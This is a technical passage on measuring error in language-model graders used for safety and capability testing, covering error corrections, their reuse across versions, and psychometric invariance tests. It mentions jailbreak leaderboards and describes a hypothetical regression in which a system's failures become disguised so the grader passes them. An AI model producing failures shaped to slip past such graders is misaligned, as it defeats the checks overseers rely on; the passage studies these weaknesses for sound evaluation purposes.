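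Low sensitivity would have a large effect on this leaderboard because a jailbreak counts as "universal" only if the grader flags at least 75% of the responses it produces in one area, such as chemical weapons. If the grader caught only 60% of one model's failures, as with configuration B, it would flag on average about 60% of the responses from a jailbreak that always worked, so even that jailbreak would rarely qualify. The model could then have a count of zero universal jailbreaks despite being easy to break.

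Grader error probably isn't the main reason that Claude and GPT models did so well. The labellers found no failures in 100 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7, which puts its average failure rate below about 4%, regardless of the grader's sensitivity. Tests of expert-designed jailbreaks turned up 385 universal ones for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is hard to attribute to grader error alone. But a few jailbreaks could still work very well despite a low average failure rate, and we can't tell from the labels whether the grader would have caught them.

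The same difficulty would arise when comparing two strong configurations. If a safeguard fails 0.5% of the time, 1,000 labelled outputs will contain about five failures. If the grader catches four of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.38 to 0.96, which includes both the 0.95 for configuration A and the 0.60 for configuration B. Testers could instead measure sensitivity on a weaker configuration, which fails more often, but its failures may be the blatant ones that the stronger safeguard prevents.

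## Can an error correction be carried from one version to the next?

Testers who know a grader's error rates can calculate the true failure rate from the flagged rate. But those error rates are often estimated from human labels on an earlier version of the system. If the old error rates still hold, testers can correct the new version's flagged rate without new human labels. If they don't, the corrected comparison between versions may be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

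### Working backwards from the flagged rate

The flagged rate q equals (1 − Sp) + J·p, where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. Subtracting the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp, removes the flags a system would get even if it never failed. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinkage. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.99 and a flagged rate of 4.56%, the corrected rate is (0.0456 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 4.0%.

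The corrected rate has its own uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. With failures as the positive class, Lee and colleagues' formula for its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_A] / J²,

where n is the number of graded outputs, m_F the number of labelled failures and m_A the number of labelled acceptable outputs. Suppose testers grade 10,000 outputs and take the error rates from the earlier sample of 40 failures and 960 acceptable outputs. The 95% interval is then about 4.0% ± 0.9 points. More than half of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, even though it rests on 24 times as many labels, because nearly all the outputs are acceptable and can draw false alarms.

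Because J² is in the denominator, the corrected estimate is less precise when the grader is weak. If J were 0.3 instead of 0.9 and the numerator stayed the same, the interval would be three times as wide.

### The case for reuse

Lee and colleagues argue that this correction stays unbiased when the labelled outputs and the tested outputs come from different distributions, while other common corrections can become biased. Fiedler points out that their argument requires the grader's verdicts to depend only on whether an output is a failure. If so, sensitivity and specificity are the same for every version, and an update can change only p.

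This correction has an advantage over others when that condition holds. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 4% to 12% and the grader's error rates don't change. The grader then flags 11.68% of outputs, which the formula converts to exactly 12%. Testers might instead reuse the share of flagged outputs that were failures in the old version (79%) and the share of passed outputs that were failures (0.4%). They would then estimate a failure rate of 9.6% for the new version, which is too low because both shares depend on how common failures are.

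There is also some evidence that a correction can survive ordinary changes to a system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Their grader gives scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so they learned a conversion from those scores to reference labels on one base system. They checked it on four others, using a small labelled sample from each.

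The conversion passed the check for a clone of the base system, a premium model and a system with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on average. That error is large compared with 0.72, which Landesberg and Narayan use as an example of a system's average quality.

These results give only limited support for reuse. The reference labels came from GPT-5, which may make some of the same mistakes as the grader, and a small sample could miss a shift that matters when two versions are close. The conversion also failed on the system that behaved worst, which is the case that would worry a safety tester most.

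### Why the correction amplifies a shift

When the error rates do change, the new version's flagged rate is

q_new = (1 − Sp_old) + J_old·p_new + δ,

where δ is the part of the flagged rate that comes from the change in error rates. Applying the correction with the old error rates removes 1 − Sp_old and divides the rest by J_old, which gives

corrected p_new = p_new + δ / J_old.

The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the differential error, because J_old is less than 1. Li derives this for pairs of versions, and Fiedler derives an equivalent result for pairs of models.

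In the hidden regression described earlier, the true failure rate rose from 4% to 6% while the flagged rate fell from 4.56% to 4.24%. Correcting the new version with the old error rates gives (0.0424 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 3.64%. The error is −2.36 points, which is δ (−2.10) divided by 0.89. The flagged rate fell by 0.32 points, and the corrected rate fell by 0.36. Testers would report a slightly larger false improvement, and would probably trust it more because they had corrected for grader error.

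Correcting both versions with the old version's error rates cannot fix a comparison that ranks them in the wrong order. The 1 − Sp terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J_old, and its sign stays the same as long as J_old is positive.

Whether the correction brings the size of the difference closer to the truth depends on δ and on the true difference D:

- If δ has the opposite sign to D, the correction makes the error larger whenever the raw comparison already has the wrong sign, and smaller whenever it has the right one.
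- If δ has the same sign as D, the correction helps only when δ is smaller than J(1 − J)/(1 + J) times D. With a J of 0.3, that is about 16% of the true difference.

The limit is low because the correction removes the shrinkage that was partly offsetting δ. In Li's study of coding agents, δ usually had the same sign as the true change and was about as large, so reusing the correction was unlikely to work.

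### How much error reuse adds in practice

Li tested reusing error corrections on the 20 pairs of successive coding agents. For each pair and grader, Li measured the grader's error rates on the old agent's patches, used them to correct the new agent's success rate, and compared the result with the software tests. Li did the same for web agents and customer-service agents, but with pairs of different agents rather than successive versions.

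| Agents compared | Mean error of raw comparison | Mean error after correction | Comparisons made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 59 of 60 |
| Web | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 58% of 180 |
| Customer service, airline | about 7 points | 28 points | 8 of 8 |
| Customer service, retail | about 11 points | 46 points | 8 of 8 |

An error of 19.5 points is more than three times the average true improvement between the coding agents, which was about 6 points. Li had to clip 35% of the corrected rates because they fell below 0% or above 100%. The comparisons that needed no clipping were just as inaccurate, with errors about five times those of the raw comparison.

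Some of this damage would occur even if a grader treated every agent alike. The graders' J values on these pairs were low, and dividing by a small J enlarges sampling noise as well as δ. To separate the two causes, Li simulated graders that had no agent-specific error. Reuse multiplied their average error by 1.7 when the simulation preserved how hard each task was to judge, and by 1.5 when it used only each grader's overall error rates. The real graders' error grew by a factor of 5.2, more than in any of the 200 simulations of either kind.

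If noise and low J had multiplied the real graders' average raw error of 3.8 points by 1.7, the error after correction would have been about 6.5 points. By this estimate, noise and low J explain about a third of the 19.5 points, and differences in how the graders treated the agents explain most of the rest. The estimate is rough because the simulated graders' raw errors may not have averaged 3.8 points.

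The size of the increase is uncertain. Li resampled the tasks to measure that uncertainty. In about a quarter of the resamples, at least one grader had a J of zero or less on an old agent, which makes the correction meaningless. Li excluded those resamples, so the reported intervals are based only on resamples in which the correction was possible.

The effect of reusing a correction also varied between graders. Claude Opus 5.5 did not judge every patch, but on those it did, reuse raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. A developer with a better grader than the other three could therefore lose much less accuracy from reuse.

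The web-agent results are the clearest evidence that differential error matters apart from noise. The graders there had higher J values, and in the simulations reusing the correction reduced the average error by 15% or left it unchanged, but with the real graders it raised the error by 55%. J was much lower for the customer-service graders. On the retail tasks it was 0.11 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.13 for GPT-5 mini, so a 5-point difference between two agents in how often a grader flagged their outputs could become an error of about 40 points.

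### A confident answer in the wrong direction

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, described earlier, shows how reusing a correction can affect a single result. The two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the benchmark's answer key.

Fiedler treated Qwen 2.5 7B as the existing model, with labels for a third of the questions, and Gemma 3 12B as a challenger with none. The correction for both models used error rates measured on Qwen. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

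| Subject and grader | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
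| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

The corrected gap is further from the true gap than the raw gap is in all eight rows. It is also close to the raw gap divided by the grader's J on Qwen, as expected from the algebra.

The worst result was in biology with Mistral Large as the grader, where the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points). Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The correction applied Qwen's 1% rate to Gemma, so it counted the extra rejections as real mistakes. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, much further from the true 77% than the 70% from the raw verdicts.

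Both corrected comparisons were also confidently wrong in mathematics, where comparing J values would not have revealed the problem. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in Mistral Large's error rates accounted for about −5.4 points of the −7.3-point error in Gemma's corrected accuracy.

Even equal J values would not guarantee a safe correction, because a grader could raise more false alarms on one model than on the other but miss fewer of its failures, leaving J the same. In engineering, Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but it was also somewhat less likely to reject Gemma's correct answers than Qwen's. Its J values for the two models did not differ detectably, yet the corrected gap between them was still 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2.

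Fiedler also measured the error rates on each model separately and used the same formula. In biology, this removed the confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide, because J on Gemma was close to zero. Current labels remove the bias from reusing error rates, but they don't make this formula precise when the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Other estimators make better use of the same labels.

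### Separate error rates for each kind of output

A less demanding way to reuse old labels is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each kind of output. Testers then correct the new version's flagged rate within each kind and average the results, weighting each kind by its share of the new version's outputs.

The grader in the earlier example catches 95% of failures on malware prompts and 60% on chemistry prompts, with a specificity of 0.99 on both. In a hypothetical test with 500 prompts of each type, the old version fails on 40 malware prompts and 10 chemistry prompts, a failure rate of 5%. The new version fails on 20 malware prompts and 40 chemistry prompts, a rate of 6%.

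| | Malware prompts | Chemistry prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version's true failure rate | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| New version's flagged rate | 4.76% | 5.72% | 5.24% |
| J for this type of prompt, or overall on the old version | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Corrected rate | 4% | 8% | 4.9% |

The single overall correction gives 4.9% and makes the new version look slightly better than the old one. Averaging the two separate corrections gives the right answer, 6%.

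Ameur and colleagues work out when this repair succeeds. They assume that the grader is equally likely to misjudge two outputs with the same measured features and the same true label, whichever agent produced them. A single overall correction then has a bias of δ / J_old, where δ depends on whether the new agent produces more of the kinds of output the grader judges badly. A grader with high average accuracy can therefore produce a large bias. The correction ranks two agents in the wrong order when the difference between their biases is larger than the true difference between them and has the opposite sign.

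Asking the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably reduce this bias. If the verdicts are independent, a vote of three raises a 95% chance of catching a blatant failure to about 99%, but lowers a 45% chance of catching a hedged one to about 43%. This widens the gap between the two detection rates, so a change in the mix of failures could increase the bias.

Ameur and colleagues also ran 250 simulations of four agents. For the single overall correction, they used the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so a shortage of labels could not explain any failure. Its estimate for one agent was still off by 24.5 points on average. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly. When they used the exact error rates for each kind of output instead, the average error fell from 16.8 points to 1.8.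 The simulation satisfied their assumption by design, so it shows how well the repair works when the right features are available, but not how often testers have them.

An earlier analysis of real web agents corrected each agent's success rate using error rates measured on the other agents. The corrected rates had errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

A practical obstacle is that every kind of output needs enough labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated outputs into 48 kinds by length, task family and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each:

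| Labelled outputs | Share of the new agent's outputs that are of a sufficiently labelled kind | Average error of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 points |

For kinds without enough labels, the correction fell back on the overall error rates, which brought back much of the bias. Getting enough labels would be harder in safety tests because failures are rarer. Five failures in each of 48 kinds is 240 in total, so testing a system that fails 4% of the time would take at least 6,000 labelled outputs, even if the failures were spread evenly across kinds.

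A deeper problem is that testers have to know in advance which features mislead the grader. The mixed tool calls and replies that led GPT-6 Sol to prefer the worse customer-service agent are easy to count, but Li found them only after seeing the reversal. Li's coding results suggest that such gaps in testers' knowledge are common, because even a correction for each individual issue could not have removed the agent-specific part of the graders' error.

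### Borrowing from past human judgments

Testers can fit a statistical model of how a grader's bias varies with the features of an output, instead of sorting outputs into kinds. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to rank a new model that no person has yet compared with any other. Its method, ANCHOR, needs past comparisons by people and by language-model graders, plus the graders' comparisons of the new model with older ones.

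ANCHOR gives each model a score, such that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one model's answers. For a grader, it assumes that

log-odds of preferring the new model's answer = c × (difference in human scores) + (bias towards the new answer − bias towards the old answer).

The factor c measures how strongly the grader responds to differences that people care about. The bias terms depend on features such as length and formatting. ANCHOR estimates c and the biases from past comparisons, then solves for the new model's score.

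Suppose a grader prefers a new model's answers 65% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.62. If c is 0.8 and the new answers' greater length adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the difference in human scores is (0.62 − 0.4) / 0.8, or about 0.27. People would then prefer the new model's answers about 57% of the time.

On data from Chatbot Arena, Zhou and colleagues report that ANCHOR estimated new models' scores and ranks more accurately than the competing methods they tried. But ANCHOR assumes that the grader applies the same c and the same biases to the new model as to the old ones. It also requires the new model's answers to have features that appeared in past comparisons, and it leaves out any model-specific effect that those features don't capture. If the new model in the example also had an unmeasured habit that added 0.3 to the grader's log-odds, people would prefer it only about 47% of the time.

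ANCHOR estimates which model people prefer, so it also cannot directly replace a corrected failure rate. People may prefer a model that fails more often on a safety test.

### Reporting a range

If the old labels don't cover some of the new version's outputs, testers can report a range of possible failure rates. Ameur and colleagues apply the correction to the kinds of output that have enough labels. They then get the lowest possible rate by assuming that none of the remaining outputs are failures, and the highest by assuming that all of them are.

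In one example, a fifth of an agent's outputs are of a kind with no usable labels, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 35.5% to 55.5%. The true rate is 47.5%. Applying the error rates for short attempts to all outputs gives 56.9%, which is outside the range, so the method rules out an estimate that testers might otherwise have reported.

Such a range may be too wide to use when failures are rare. If 95% of a new version's outputs are of familiar kinds, and failures among them make up 3% of all outputs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If testers have good reason to believe that no more than, say, 20% of unfamiliar outputs fail, the upper limit drops to 4%.

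Testers can also vary the grader's error rates within plausible limits. In the hidden regression, they might suspect that the grader's sensitivity on the new version is between 0.90, its old value, and 0.60, its sensitivity to disguised failures. With specificity fixed at 0.99, the corrected failure rate would be between 3.6% and 5.5%. This range includes the old version's 4%, so the testers would know not to claim an improvement. But the range can miss the true rate if the limits are wrong. Here it misses the true rate of 6% because the real sensitivity was 0.55, below the assumed minimum.

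When ranges overlap, ranking them by their midpoints can be badly wrong. Ameur and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons in which the midpoints were slightly off-centre. Ranking by midpoint never recovered the full true order. Declaring one agent better only when its whole range was above the other's never contradicted that order, but it left some pairs unranked.

### A grader that flags nothing

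No correction can recover failures from a grader that is no more likely to flag a failure than a success. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, and an automated check that decides whether each test conversation passes. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The system's known faults included losing track of the customer's basket and mishandling confirmations.

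When the grader flags nothing, the correction's numerator is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected failure rate is at most zero whatever the grader's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flagged rate of zero gives no information about the true failure rate.

That conclusion holds for their check but not in general. Zero flags in 100 conversations puts the flagged rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. If the testers knew that the grader caught 90% of failures in the current system, the true failure rate would be below about 4%. If it caught 20%, the limit would be about 18%. Zero flags put no limit on the true failure rate only if the grader might catch no failures at all.

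The check's detection rate was probably zero for most defects in this system. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores from the language model that graded quality. In 220 conversations, that model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults with confirmations or the basket. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail. Here testers could recover much of the lost information by using the quality grader's scores and notes in the pass-or-fail decision, but not by adjusting the flagged rate.

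Zhang and colleagues also estimate what the true failure rate would be if a low-sensitivity check did flag any failures. If it flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of failures, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and specificity. They present this as an illustration, because they never measured specificity and their sensitivity figure counts recurring patterns of defects rather than individual conversations.

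Reusing an old correction can hide the same problem when the flagged rate isn't zero. In the earlier example, the developer trained the system until only disguised failures remained, and the grader passed all of them. The grader would still flag about 1% of outputs by mistake. Correcting that rate with the old sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99 gives an estimated failure rate of zero, whether the system fails 0.4% or 4% of the time.

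## How can one test whether a grader measures two versions alike?

A correction measured on one version works on the next only if the grader makes the same errors on both. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, has methods for checking this, because an exam or questionnaire may work differently for different groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. A difference between the groups' average scores may then come from the test rather than from the people.

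Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, called the property measurement invariance. A score is invariant across groups if

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η),

where y is the score, η is the true quality that the test is meant to measure, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. As Wu, Li and Zumbo explain it, the probability of a given score depends only on the true score, and knowing the group adds nothing. For a grader, outputs take the place of people and versions of the system take the place of groups. One version may still be better than the other. Outputs of equal quality just need to have the same chance of each score, whichever version wrote them.

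A grader can be invariant, treating all versions alike, and still be useless, for example if it never flags anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a related problem in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, although they use "invariance" to mean that a grader's verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Graders that were highly invariant in this sense averaged 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity to changes that should have affected the verdict.

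### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians usually test for invariance in steps, with a model that has one underlying factor. Suppose a grader scores each output on several criteria, such as compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Its score on criterion i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i,

where ξ is the output's true harmfulness. The intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero, the loading λ_i is how much the score rises with each unit of harmfulness, and the residual ε_i is everything else that affects the score. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before:

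| Level | What must be the same for both versions |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which factor |
| Metric | The loadings as well |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well |
| Strict | The variances of the residuals as well |

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), the questionnaires failed at the first level. People's answers to one of them separate cleanly into five personality factors, but the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not. The models also often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. A grader could fail similarly if high scores for "harmful detail" reflected dangerous instructions in the old version's outputs but long safety explanations in the new version's. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) warns that testers cannot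 assume invariance even between two language models.

Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, as *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, also notes. A version's average score is α + λ times its average harmfulness, where α is the intercept and λ is the loading. If α and λ are the same for both versions, the difference in average scores is λ times the true difference in average harmfulness. If the loading is 0.8 for both but the intercept is 1.0 for the old version and 0.5 for the new one, the new version will score half a point lower even if it is equally harmful.

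Residual variances don't affect averages, so most studies skip the last level, according to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*. AI testers have more reason to check it because they often flag answers whose scores cross a threshold. Suppose harmless answers have an expected score of 3 and the grader flags anything above 4. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it flags about 2% of these answers. If the standard deviation is 1, it flags about 16%, although the average score is still 3. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance, and those decisions often depend on a cut-off too.

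A grader that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has fewer distinct levels of invariance to test. If H is 1 for a true failure and 0 for an acceptable output, the chance of a flag is (1 − Sp) + J·H. The intercept, 1 − Sp, is the false-alarm rate, and the loading, J, is Youden's J. These two numbers also determine the residual variance, so scalar and strict invariance are equivalent here, and both mean that sensitivity and specificity are equal on the two versions. Equal J values alone give only metric invariance, which is why similar values were not enough to make Fiedler's engineering comparison valid.

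### Differential item functioning

Exam designers check individual questions for differential item functioning. A question shows it if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering correctly. For a grader, with the true label in place of ability, this is differential error. Testers can look for it with a logistic model:

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁H + β₂V + β₃HV,

where V is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. β₂ is the effect of the version on acceptable outputs, and β₂ + β₃ is its effect on true failures. The grader is invariant if β₂ and β₃ are both zero, so testers should compare the full model with one that lacks both terms. Testing only β₃ would miss a grader that had become more lenient towards everything from the new version.

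Suppose a grader flags 90 of 100 failures by the old version and 55 of 100 by the new one. The odds of a flag are 90/10 = 9 for the old version and 55/45 ≈ 1.22 for the new one, so the odds ratio is about 7.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 15.8. If the grader also flags 1% of acceptable outputs from each version, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is about −2.0, which is minus the natural logarithm of 7.4.

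The odds ratio is a poor guide to how much harm the difference does. A fall in sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.3% also has an odds ratio of about 7 but would barely change the flagged rate. Testers should therefore also report the sensitivities and specificities.

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines odds ratios from several groups of tasks. For true failures in task group k, let a be the number of old-version failures that the grader flags, b the number it passes, c and d the same counts for the new version, and n the total. Then

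combined odds ratio = Σ(a_k·d_k / n_k) / Σ(b_k·c_k / n_k).

With a single group, this gives (90 × 45) / (10 × 55), or 7.4 again. Testers can do the same calculation for acceptable outputs to look for differences in false alarms.

### What changes when testers group by task

Suppose the 200 failures in the example came from two kinds of prompt:

| | Old version's failures flagged | New version's failures flagged |
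|---|---|---|
| Phishing prompts | 80 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| Chemistry prompts | 10 of 20 | 45 of 90 |
| All prompts | 90 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The grader catches every phishing failure and half of the chemistry failures from each version. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is therefore 1, although the odds ratio for all prompts together is 7.4. The phishing failures don't affect the Mantel–Haenszel ratio, because the grader catches all of them.

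Both figures are right. The 7.4 shows that the old version's overall sensitivity of 90% does not apply to the new version, but the 1 suggests that separate error rates for phishing and chemistry might still apply.

The groups can be as small as a single task. If each version attempts each task once, the combined odds ratio depends only on tasks where both versions fail and the grader flags just one of them. Suppose both versions fail on 60 tasks. The grader flags only the old version's failure on 24, flags only the new version's on 6, and gives both the same verdict on the other 30. The odds ratio is 24/6 = 4, and McNemar's test, which checks whether chance could explain such a split, gives a p-value of about 0.001. Li used this test alongside the permutation test described earlier.

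Comparing verdicts on the same task rules out differences in task mix, but it discards a lot of data. Two good safeguards may share very few failures. If the grader's verdicts differ on only eight shared failures, even a 7–1 split gives a p-value of 0.07. Failures on tasks that the other version got right are excluded, and the grader may be least accurate on those.

Testers could also group outputs by length or style. This can help explain why the grader's error differs between versions, but it can also hide the difference. If the grader misses more of the new version's failures because they are longer, comparing only outputs of equal length would make the grader look invariant when it is not.

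### The problem of matching

Exam designers usually compare people of equal ability by matching them on their total score, which works because one question is only a small part of an exam. But testers who match outputs on the grader's own scores are reasoning in a circle. Suppose a grader scores harmfulness from 1 to 10, flags anything above 5, and scores every output from the new version two points too low. Because the score determines the flag, the grader flags both versions equally often among outputs with the same score, and the test finds no difference.

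Splitting the grader's judgment into several criteria only partly solves this. If one criterion is unfair to the new version, testers can detect that by comparing outputs from the two versions that have the same total on the other criteria. If all the criteria are equally lenient toward the new version, that total is also too low, and the new version's outputs look safer than they are. Psychometricians often "purify" the total by removing questions that seem to work differently between groups and then repeating the test, but this works only if enough of the remaining questions are fair.

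Some outside standard is therefore necessary. Reference labels are the most direct one. Another option is to include anchor items, which are criteria that testers trust to work the same way for both versions, such as whether a piece of code runs. (These are not the anchor sets of stored outputs described earlier.)

Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a grader's verdicts reveal little about its accuracy without labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the items wrong. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank people, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Someone who read KR-20 as the grader's reliability would therefore have rated an error-free grader about the same.

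The close match was partly luck, because the grader's errors clustered in a way that raised KR-20. More generally, Zhu's simulations showed that with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A new version with outputs more uniform in quality could therefore make the grader seem less reliable even if the grader's error rate stayed the same.

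Matching on reference labels has its own problem, because the labels contain errors. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 on both versions, so it is invariant. The old version fails 4% of the time and the new one 2%. Labellers find every true failure, but also mark 1% of acceptable outputs as failures, independently of the grader. For 10,000 outputs from each version:

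| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 400 | 200 |
| Acceptable outputs that labellers mark as failures | 96 | 98 |
| All labelled failures | 496 | 298 |
| Labelled failures that the grader flags | 361 | 181 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 73% | 61% |

True failures are rarer in the new version, so labelling mistakes make up a larger share of its labelled failures. This alone makes the grader seem to miss far more of the new version's failures, and with these numbers the difference is statistically significant. Testers could reduce this problem by having a second person check every labelled failure, including those the grader flagged.

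*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of language models that grade student essays, encountered a similar effect. The models seemed to overrate the weakest fifth of essays by 62 points out of 1,000 and underrate the strongest fifth by 216. But some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a human rater was unusually harsh, so a fair grader would score them higher. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of essays that each had two human raters, grouping the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other's. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

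### Showing that there is no difference

An invariance test may find no difference only because it had too little data. Suppose the grader flags 9 of 10 failures by the old version and 6 of 10 by the new one. The p-value is 0.30, so the difference is not statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in sensitivity runs from −8 to +60 percentage points, which includes both zero and the 35-point fall in the earlier example.

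Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Psychometricians face this when they compare the fit of models for successive levels of invariance. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* notes that the usual chi-square test is sensitive to sample size, so it also applies rules of thumb for how much the fit may worsen. Those rules don't set an acceptable level of error for a failure rate.

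Testers can use an equivalence test to check whether a grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is similar for two versions. They state a margin in advance and assume that the sensitivities differ by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. In the common form of the test, with a 5% error rate, they conclude that the sensitivities are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference is within the margin. Suppose the grader flags 90 of 100 failures from each version. The observed difference is zero, but the interval is about ±7 points. This shows that the sensitivities are within 10 points of each other, but not that they are within 5. For an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, testers would need about 620 failures from each version, even if both true sensitivities were exactly 90%.

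The margin should depend on the decision testers have to make. Suppose they want to be sure that grader error cannot reverse a true difference of one percentage point between versions that fail about 4% of the time. With a J of 0.89, the differential error δ has to stay below 0.89 points. Margins of 10 points for sensitivity and half a point for specificity would meet this limit, since changes of that size contribute 0.4 and 0.48 points to δ, for a total of 0.88. The specificity margin is much harder to establish. With a specificity of 99%, it would take about 6,800 labelled acceptable outputs from each version, while the sensitivity margin would take about 150 labelled failures.

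A comparison can also show neither a clear difference nor equivalence, which should be common when failures are rare. Testers then don't know whether the grader is invariant.

### Psychometric studies of graders

Sunkavalli's study includes equivalence tests for new versions of the grader, not of the system it grades. Twelve language models each scored the same 977 Portuguese essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The analysis treated the language models like human examiners, who can differ in severity, meaning how harshly they score work of the same quality. In the statistical model, the log-odds of the next higher score equalled the essay's quality minus the grader's severity, minus terms for the criterion, the repetition and the step on the scale.

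The graders' average scores differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a grader's scores doesn't change the correlation, so correlation cannot detect a change in the intercept. On four sets of English essays, the most and least severe graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by at most 1%. Part of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of 11 graders with a single pair of people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

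Sunkavalli predicted that updating a grader would change its severity while its agreement with the human scores stayed equivalent. Sunkavalli measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect, and counted a difference within ±0.02 as equivalent.

| Grader update | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
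| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were statistically clear, but the prediction failed because agreement was not shown to be equivalent for any pair. For the first four pairs, the interval excludes zero, so agreement changed. The Llama interval includes zero but also extends beyond +0.02, so it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. An ordinary significance test would have found no difference for that pair, which a careless reader might have taken to mean that the update left agreement unchanged.

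These severity estimates are convincing because every grader scored the same essays, so testers can compare two graders without knowing the essays' true quality. The same design doesn't work for two versions of a graded system, because they write different outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also studies a change in the grader, comparing successive releases of MiniMax-M2 in that role.

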